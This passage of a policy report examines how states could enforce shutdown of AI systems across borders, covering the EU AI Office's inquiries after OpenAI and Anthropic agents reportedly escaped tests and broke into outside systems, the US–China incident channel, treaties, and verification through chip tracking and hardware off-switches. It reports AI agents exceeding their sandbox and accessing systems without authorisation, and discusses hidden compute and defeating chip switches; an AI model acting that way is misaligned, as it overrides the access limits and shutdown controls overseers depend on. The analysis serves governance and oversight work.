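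Clearview then took the dispute over jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The company denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Even if the regulator wins, it may never collect the fine, since URM Consulting considers fines on companies without British assets practically unenforceable (*ICO’s Appeal in Clearview AI Case Upheld*).

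An American lawsuit was more effective. In 2022 Clearview settled a case in Illinois by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. The Illinois court could punish the company for breaking that agreement.

Clearview is close to a worst case for enforcement because it had little European business to lose. A provider with thousands of European customers would be much less likely to ignore an order. The Dutch regulator has looked into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible, which could matter if they travel to Europe. But the developers most willing to ignore a stop order may well be those with the least to lose in the country issuing it.

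### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model under test gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies do a lot of business in Europe, so the dispute is about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July 2026, two days before it gained its enforcement powers.

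MLex (2026) reports that by early September the AI Office had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes questions about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

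*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

The companies' best defence may be an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it is a stretch to treat a model's escape from a test as putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the act during testing but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office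 Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives both statements and notes that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission. The act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commission's more promising argument, which it made to MLex, is that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are outside the act. This matters because an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. The exemption would be less useful to a company whose model was already on sale.

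Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, finds the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately too uncertain. He told MLex that the act would need updating if the exemption covered models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the current act can't be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" for such models. Scannell's reading of the text is simpler, but Uuk's fits the act's purpose better, because the act requires providers of the most advanced models to reduce the risk of losing control of them, and a model can escape before its release.

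Scannell also told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. This seems to conflict with article 93, which lets the Commission request such a restriction and fine a provider that refuses. His stronger point is that a restriction might not matter if the model remained available on the internet. It would matter even less for a model that nobody had released. If a test in California went wrong again, the Commission could threaten to fine the company or restrict its European sales, but it could not send anyone to end the test.

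The Commission also depends on companies to tell it about incidents abroad. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that future incidents may not be reportable. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes one alternative, a confidential channel for people who work with providers. An engineer in San Francisco could use it to warn the AI Office without help from the US government.

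### Asking another state to act

A state that can't compel the company directly can ask a state that can. The formal route in criminal cases is mutual legal assistance. A German prosecutor who wanted records from the server in Singapore would send a request through Germany's central authority to Singapore's, which would check it against local law and, if necessary, get a court order. The cloud company would then hand over the records, and the two authorities would pass them back to the prosecutor.

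This is far too slow for a running agent. In 2013 a White House review group found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that six to 24 months was normal among the countries it assessed. At 200 payments an hour, the bank's agent could make about 1.4 million payments in ten months.

The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime speeds up the first step. Each member state must have a contact point available day and night, and can ask another member to have data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a full request. A wider United Nations cybercrime convention, adopted in 2024, needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The EU has gone further. Since August 2026, a prosecutor in one member country has been able to order a service provider in another to produce electronic evidence within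 ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

An agent can do serious damage even in eight hours, and these orders can be used to obtain evidence but not to shut a system down. They also require a criminal investigation, and if the bank's agent is simply faulty, there may be no crime to investigate. No general treaty obliges one country to carry out another's order to stop an AI system, although there are proposals for states to recognise each other's orders.

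Police have worked together to shut down criminal software in many countries, most often botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a criminal controls. In November 2016, after more than four years of investigation, authorities and companies from 30 countries took down Avalanche, a network that criminals used to run botnets and spread malware. They seized 39 servers, had another 221 taken offline, and seized or blocked more than 800,000 web domains.

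The action against the Emotet botnet in January 2021 came closer to an off-switch. German investigators had started work in August 2018, and eight countries eventually took part. Police seized control of the servers that sent the botnet its instructions, then used them to send infected computers an update that removed Emotet in April. The update reached machines in many countries without separate permission from each owner, but Emotet was back by November.

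These operations show that states can agree to act at the same moment in many places. But the states had years to prepare, and the botnets didn't change their methods in response to the investigators' plans, as a capable AI agent might. The countries also agreed that they were dealing with a crime, whereas governments could easily disagree about whether a valuable AI model was dangerous enough to stop.

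### When another country holds the switch

Governments also worry that a foreign stop order could disable systems in their own country. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. European sanctions had led an American supplier to disable an Indian company's systems for a few days, without any European official acting in India.

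The June 2026 directive raised the same fear about AI models. European governments have responded partly by trying to build alternatives. In July the AI Office published a report, based on input from more than 100 experts, on how the EU could strengthen its sovereignty in frontier AI (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports record investment in AI infrastructure inside the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said Europe cannot rely only on foreign suppliers for capabilities critical to its security, though she acknowledged that frontier models are expensive to build (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

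A European model would remove only part of the dependence on the United States. If a French model ran on an American cloud company's servers, an American order to that company could still interrupt it. A European cloud company would probably still need American chips, although it could keep using the chips it already had if export controls blocked new ones.

States can also forbid companies to obey foreign orders. The EU's 1996 "blocking statute" bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran. It applies only to the foreign laws it lists. If the EU extended it to American orders on AI, a provider's European subsidiary might have to break either American or European law.

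Companies provide some of the protection. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep the services running if it lost. This would reassure a hospital that feared a political shutdown, but it could also delay a justified order while a dangerous agent kept running on those servers.

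## What have states promised one another?

Governments have made several promises about AI since 2023, including a treaty, agreements between Washington and Beijing, and declarations about weapons. None of them obliges a state to stop an AI system at another state's request, such as a request from Germany that Singapore turn off a server running a dangerous agent.

| Undertaking | Who makes it | What they promise | What follows a breach |
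|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it, and the EU if it does | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Talks with the other parties |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | Nothing beyond discussion | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Discuss risks and set up a way to communicate about incidents | Nothing stated |
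| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Both governments, by the American account | Keep a human involved in military decisions | Nothing stated |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia | Safeguards, such as being able to deactivate a system | Nothing, because it isn't legally binding |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By September 2025, it still didn't have enough ratifications.

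A state that joins the convention must ensure that AI used by its public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, the state can either apply the convention's duties directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". The United States, which signed in 2024, could therefore ratify the convention without applying its specific duties to private AI developers.

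Article 16(4) comes closest to a shutdown rule. Each state must assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state can comply by making the assessment and deciding that no measure is needed.

The convention doesn't cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover a test from which agents escape, but only if the escape threatened people's rights and not just a company's servers.

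Each state that joins the convention must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years, and regularly after that. If two states disagree about whether one of them has complied, they negotiate or choose another peaceful way to settle it. The convention creates no court and no fines, so a state that violates it breaks international law but may face little more than damage to its reputation.

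Membership also limits the convention's reach. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the text, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Five were Latin American, and none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. In the payments case, the convention could one day bind the United States and, through the EU, Germany. Singapore and Brazil took no part in the negotiations, although the parties could invite them to join later.

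### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN includes all four of those countries but has asked much less of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

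The panel's job is to summarise research in an annual report that informs policy without prescribing any. It can't require a laboratory to hand over a model or its test results. The dialogue brings governments together once a year, with the first two meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Under the resolution, the chairs are to summarise the discussion, and the participants have no power to adopt rules.

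A respected panel could still help with shutdown. If it concluded that some models interfere with attempts to stop them, governments would find it harder to dismiss the evidence as a rival's propaganda. But American companies hold most of that evidence, and the US government voted against the panel.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Officials from the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive". The American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of an emergency hotline for dangers such as runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

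Later that week, Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued it for creating working-level contacts that could stop a problem from escalating.

The United States and China each published their own version of the agreement. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese text, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" and never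 mentions super intelligence. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the Chinese government expected it "in" November.

President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", so the difference in wording may not matter. But if a fairly ordinary agent caused an incident, an American official could argue that it wasn't super intelligence and that the channel didn't apply. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave the agreement a different emphasis in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), describing a joint commitment to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. That phrase fits a criminal using a model to attack a bank better than a model escaping from a test.

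Neither text defines an incident. Mercer adds in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that public statements don't reveal who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

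Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in Hangzhou and breaks into American hospital networks. American officials see an intrusion coming from China and consider retaliating. A quick call from the Chinese government could prevent retaliation, but only if the laboratory has told the government, Chinese officials think the escape is serious enough to report, and someone in Washington answers. Even then, the agreement wouldn't oblige China to stop the agent or to help the hospitals find it.

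The Cold War contacts that LaRoche points to eventually went further, creating duties both to report a dangerous incident and to try to stop it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. Eight years later, in 1971, they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The country whose weapon it was also had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it.

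### Whether the November round took place

Some people on the Chinese side wanted the US–China AI talks in November to settle the details. For *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天 spoke to someone involved in the negotiations and listed what the talks could cover. They could define a major risk and a severe loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. The account also argued that failing to report should have consequences, because the channel couldn't remain a verbal agreement.

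Bessent's list was softer. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also mentioned the direct channel, but no penalty for not using it.

There is no clear sign that the dialogue took place in November. As of the 17th, the governments hadn't announced a separate date for it, EconoTimes reports. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong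 regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination so that AI "always remains under human control". The fuller Chinese account, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation. Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue or any decision about the channel. Five days later, law professor Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due that month. Officials may have met privately, but they haven't disclosed what each side must report.

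Abiri argues that a channel for incidents helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the two sides could start more modestly by exchanging limited, nonsensitive technical information, but warns that distrust between them could hinder progress.

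The channel also excludes all other countries. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The agreement with China gives Australia no right to be alerted to such an incident, even though an American system caused this one.

### Promises about weapons

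Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he described a narrower agreement that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

The first promise would bar a drone from choosing a target alone, while the second would allow it as long as an officer had approved the operation. Neither Xinhua account of the meeting mentions military AI, so no Chinese text shows which promise China thinks it made, or whether it made one. By contrast, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments published the agreement. The September summit had also produced a plan for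 a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, separate from the AI channel.

The clearest promise about shutdown is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. States that endorse it should have safeguards against failures, including the ability to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". The OECD's clause on overriding civilian systems came a year later and is vaguer about who must act.

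Governments can be plainer about military systems because they are mostly promising to control their own equipment. An army owns its drones, trains the operators and can order them to stop without a foreign company's cooperation or a court's permission. It also has a strong reason to want an off-switch, since a malfunctioning weapon may kill its own soldiers. The promise also required little change from the United States, because the Pentagon had adopted almost the same words as its own policy in 2020.

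States also have military reasons to resist a stop requirement. An enemy can jam the radio link to a drone, so commanders may want one that carries on without it, but a drone can't receive an order to stop while its link is down. Accepting remote commands also gives the enemy something to hack. The declaration leaves each state to decide how to balance these dangers, and no other state has a right to check.

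Support for such declarations may also be weakening. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and the United States and China were among those that didn't.

Binding rules could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons and to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The members left open whether the instrument would be binding. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others support. Any new protocol would bind only the states that accept it.

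The same treaty shows how specific a stop rule can be. Under a protocol revised in 1996, anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must self-destruct, and a back-up feature must deactivate any that fail to. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Engineers can test a mine against those limits. Testing whether an army can deactivate AI systems that show "unintended behavior" would be much harder, because someone would first have to establish what the army intended.

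### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with strong means of enforcement. Its organisers released it as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly.

One red line they suggested is a "termination principle", which would ban developing any AI system that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it. This is much stronger than anything states have promised. Taken strictly, it might ban powerful open-weight models, since nobody can be sure of shutting down every copy. A government that wanted to protect open-weight models would have to reject the principle or settle for a weaker version, such as a duty to stop the copies a developer controls.

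With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have no such agreement. The year's last major opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again. But the United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. The British prime minister's proposal for a global agreement on human control is aimed at a later G20 summit, in Manchester.

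The missed deadline is weak evidence that red lines are impossible, because fifteen months is very little time to negotiate a treaty with enforcement. But it does suggest that governments that agree on human control in general are not ready to agree on which systems to ban. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* argues that governments can fix the gaps in their own laws without waiting for such an agreement, for instance by giving the bodies that test models the power to act on what they find.

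### Do soft promises lead to treaties or replace them?

People who favour starting with non-binding promises can cite the rules on nuclear accidents. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what states should report when radioactive material might cross a border. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and the Soviet Union acknowledged it two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification that September, and it took effect in October. They moved so fast partly because experts had already worked out what a useful report should contain.

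The guidelines helped because they were specific. The texts on the US–China channel contain no agreed definition of an incident and no deadline. If a serious AI accident happened tomorrow, negotiators would find more to use in the EU's code of practice or California's reporting law.

Another view is that AI may not need a treaty, because common practice can achieve much of what a treaty would. Hodes (2026), cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments harden into shared assessments, similar standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. This is plausible for the off-switch itself, since a bank may refuse to buy an agent without one, but less so for stop orders from abroad, because customers cannot make Singapore carry out a German order.

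Soft promises can also take the place of a treaty. A government under pressure to act can announce a dialogue, take credit for it and postpone the difficult decisions. The American position fits this description fairly well. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, welcomed the talks with China but wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If the United States means that, it intends the talks to remain only talks, and other governments shouldn't treat them as a step toward a treaty.

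Even so, rejecting the channel for that reason would be a mistake. Washington wouldn't have accepted a treaty in September, so the alternative was probably no agreement. The hotline to Moscow was worth having before 1971, and it didn't prevent the stricter agreement that followed. A nonbinding promise does more damage when it gives a government a reason to refuse a binding one it might otherwise have accepted. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have long worried that voluntary military declarations could do this.

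Washington and Beijing could make their promise much more useful without a treaty. They could write a one-page list of reportable incidents, name a 24-hour office in each capital, and agree that the country where an agent originated will try to stop it. Neither government would have to give up any control over its own companies to do the first two. If they can't agree on even those in Miami or soon afterwards, the channel will look more like a substitute for rules than a first step towards them.

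## Could compliance with a shared shutdown rule be verified?

If the United States and China agreed that each must try to stop dangerous agents operating from its own territory, each would want proof that the other had done so. Verification means using independent evidence to check whether a state or company is following a rule. For a shutdown rule, inspectors would have to check that a provider can stop its system, that it did so when ordered, and that no copy is running elsewhere.

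### Drills, meters and records

Inspectors can use drills to check whether a provider is able to stop a system. They would choose the hour without warning the provider, send the system a steady stream of requests from their own computers, and time how long it took to stop answering. They would then check whether the system restarted by itself. Cutting off every customer twice a year would be expensive, so they might test one group of servers at a time, but that wouldn't show that the provider could stop all of them at once.

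Auditors can cover what a drill leaves out by asking where the company stores its model weights, who can order a shutdown at 3 a.m., and whether anyone fixed the faults from the last drill. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes on-site inspectors who would question employees and examine the hardware. Even a perfect record at one company would be weak evidence that a whole country could comply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow if they wanted to.

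After a real stop order, failed requests from outside would show only that the public service had closed, because the company's own staff might still be using the model. Inspectors on site could compare the servers' power use and network traffic before and after the order. If a building drew 10 megawatts before the order and 9 afterwards, something would still be running, though it could be another customer's work.

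Better evidence would come from hardware that signed a record of which model it had run. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of twenty ways to govern models while they run, found that fifteen could build on products already in commercial use, but hardware-backed certificates for individual outputs were not among them. For now, a German official wanting proof that a server in Singapore had stopped would have to send an inspector or rely on the company's own account.

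The hardest thing to verify is that no copy of the model is running elsewhere. Drills and meters cover only the machines inspectors know about, so inspectors would also have to rule out every other machine that could run the model. A provider's records can show who downloaded the weights, unless a thief altered the records. If the model is open-weight, anyone who downloads it can share copies without the provider having any record of it.

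### Accounting for the chips

Nobody can search every computer in the world for a file, so most proposals for verification track the hardware instead. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three problems:

- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** every new AI chip has to go to a monitored facility.
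- **Detecting capacity outside control:** inspectors have to find existing chips that nobody declared.
- **Preventing escape from control:** nobody may use the chips in monitored facilities to break the agreement.

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the server. As a last resort, states could halt production.

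At monitored sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still had doubts, they could shut the site down. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a shutdown reliable because an operator can cut power to all the chips in a facility from one point. Inspectors would also have to control the backup generators and batteries.

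Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

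Two researchers compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on preventing escape from monitored sites than on new chips and hidden ones. If inspectors can't find hidden sites, they can check only what each state chooses to show them.

### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the computing threshold at which a policy stops being effective. For satellite surveillance, they put it at around 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022. A site that large usually needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The study behind the 10,000-chip figure used software to look for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that level.

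The breaking point matters because dangerous capabilities may come to require less computation to create. For example, if training a model with such a capability took 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, and better methods cut that requirement threefold each year, it would fall to 10<sup>24</sup> in about 4.2 years.

The assumed rate is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. Their range of five to 14 months would put the hundredfold fall between three and eight years away. The estimate comes from older models, so the current rate could be outside that range.

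The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum.

| Chips | Power | What a satellite could see | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 29 days |
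| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 290 days |

At $2 an hour per chip, the cost of renting the hardware would fall from about $140 million to $1.4 million. A mid-sized business, a university department or a successful criminal gang could then afford what today only a government, a large technology company or a very well-funded start-up can. They could do the work in ten months with hardware that fits in a shipping container, and newer chips would take up less space.

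Even the 10,000-chip figure holds only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone is, inspectors can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their estimate rests on a single study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they leave out ordinary gaming chips and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's inspections.

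A single hidden copy of an existing model is far too small to detect reliably, since the 100-billion-weight model described earlier needs only one server with eight chips. States could more realistically try to verify that nobody was running very many copies. A thousand of these servers would need 8,000 chips. Satellites might spot a single site housing them all, but an operator could spread them across a hundred buildings.

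### Chips that need permission to run

Inspectors wouldn't have to find a hidden chip if it stopped working without regular permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each new AI chip. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip's work:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero and won't let its part of the chip work.
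2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The authoriser stops a chip by not renewing its licence. This works even if the chip is offline and its location is unknown. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, and a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

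Licences have to last long enough that a network failure doesn't shut down a hospital, and Petrie suggests several days. But if the server in Singapore had just received a three-day licence, the bank's faulty agent could make another 14,400 payments before the licence ran out. The switch would also stop everything else running on the same chips, and Petrie leaves licences for particular models to future research. Revoking a password would work much better for the bank. The chip switch would be more useful against stolen chips or a large hidden operation.

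### How much of this exists

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor and control AI hardware by how close they are to being used. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further along.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspecting data centres, restricting chip exports, cutting off a cloud customer |
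| Near term | Checking a chip's location with software, keeping a register of chips |
| Needs research and development | Off-switches and licences in hardware, tamper-resistant counting of operations |
| Speculative | Requiring several parties to approve a training run with cryptographic keys |

The H100 already has some of the necessary parts. It holds secret keys from the factory, checks that its basic software is genuine and can send signed reports about its condition. But Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers' data, and they don't protect the chip from an owner who takes it apart. Petrie has also proposed an off-switch that would use existing security hardware. It would be quicker to introduce than new circuits but easier to defeat.

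Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls inside chips, and another four years to get them into wide use. If they started in January 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. In the illustration above, the cost of the dangerous capability would have fallen a hundredfold by early 2031. Ansari also warns that advanced chipmaking may spread to more countries in the 2030s, which would make it harder to require a switch in every chip.

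A chip made without security blocks will always run without a licence. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, the older chips would provide less than 4% of the total after four years. They would be much less useful for training the largest models, but there would still be millions of them, and eight are enough to run a copy of a model.

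### Hackers, hostile governments and smugglers

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* raises a similar objection to compulsory location tracking. Petrie's main design partly addresses this concern about hacking. Hackers couldn't send a chip an "off" command, because it doesn't accept one, and they couldn't steal the signing key from the chip, because the authoriser keeps it.

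Attackers could target the authoriser instead. Anyone who stole the key could unlock the chips, and anyone who destroyed every copy of it could disable them permanently. Petrie proposes storing backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Even so, hospitals and banks in many countries would depend on one service staying secure and online. A design fault in the blocks could also shut down chips that nobody meant to stop.

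Governments may worry more about whoever legitimately holds the key than about hackers. If the United States held it, for example, Washington could refuse licences to a country during a trade dispute. One answer is to divide the key among several governments and require a certain number of them to sign each licence.

The number of required signatures matters because this switch works by withholding permission. Suppose five governments share the key. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing, and could use that power against the others. If one signature is enough, a government can keep its own dangerous system running despite the other four. If three must sign, it takes three refusals to stop the chips. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of joint control over training runs or settled what should happen when one party doesn't answer.

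Sharing the key wouldn't reassure a buyer who suspected the chip had a second, secret switch. To check for one, Petrie suggests auditing the design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to confirm that they match it. If 1% of the chips had a secret switch, inspectors who opened 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But they would probably miss a few altered chips meant for one customer.

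Some buyers might accept a shutdown switch in their chips if the alternative were an export ban. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that controls inside chips could reduce the need for broad export bans, so that countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries of the United States could keep using the chips. This might persuade India or Brazil, but it offers little to China, which already faces export controls and has a strong reason to make its own chips.

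Smuggling shows why governments want these controls and how people might get round them. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments* cites reports that a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia products reached China's black market in one quarter. A new chip with a switch would be worth little to a smuggler who couldn't get licences, but older chips without one would still work.

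A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the switch in a few chips. Ansari doubts that it could alter thousands one by one and considers a back door added at the factory more dangerous. Ansari therefore argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find. International nuclear inspections rely on the same idea, though inspectors can look for traces only if a state lets them in.

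### Chip-tracking law and China's response

The United States is closer to requiring location checks than off-switches. In a location check, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing couldn't pass this test with a server in Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 30 milliseconds. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

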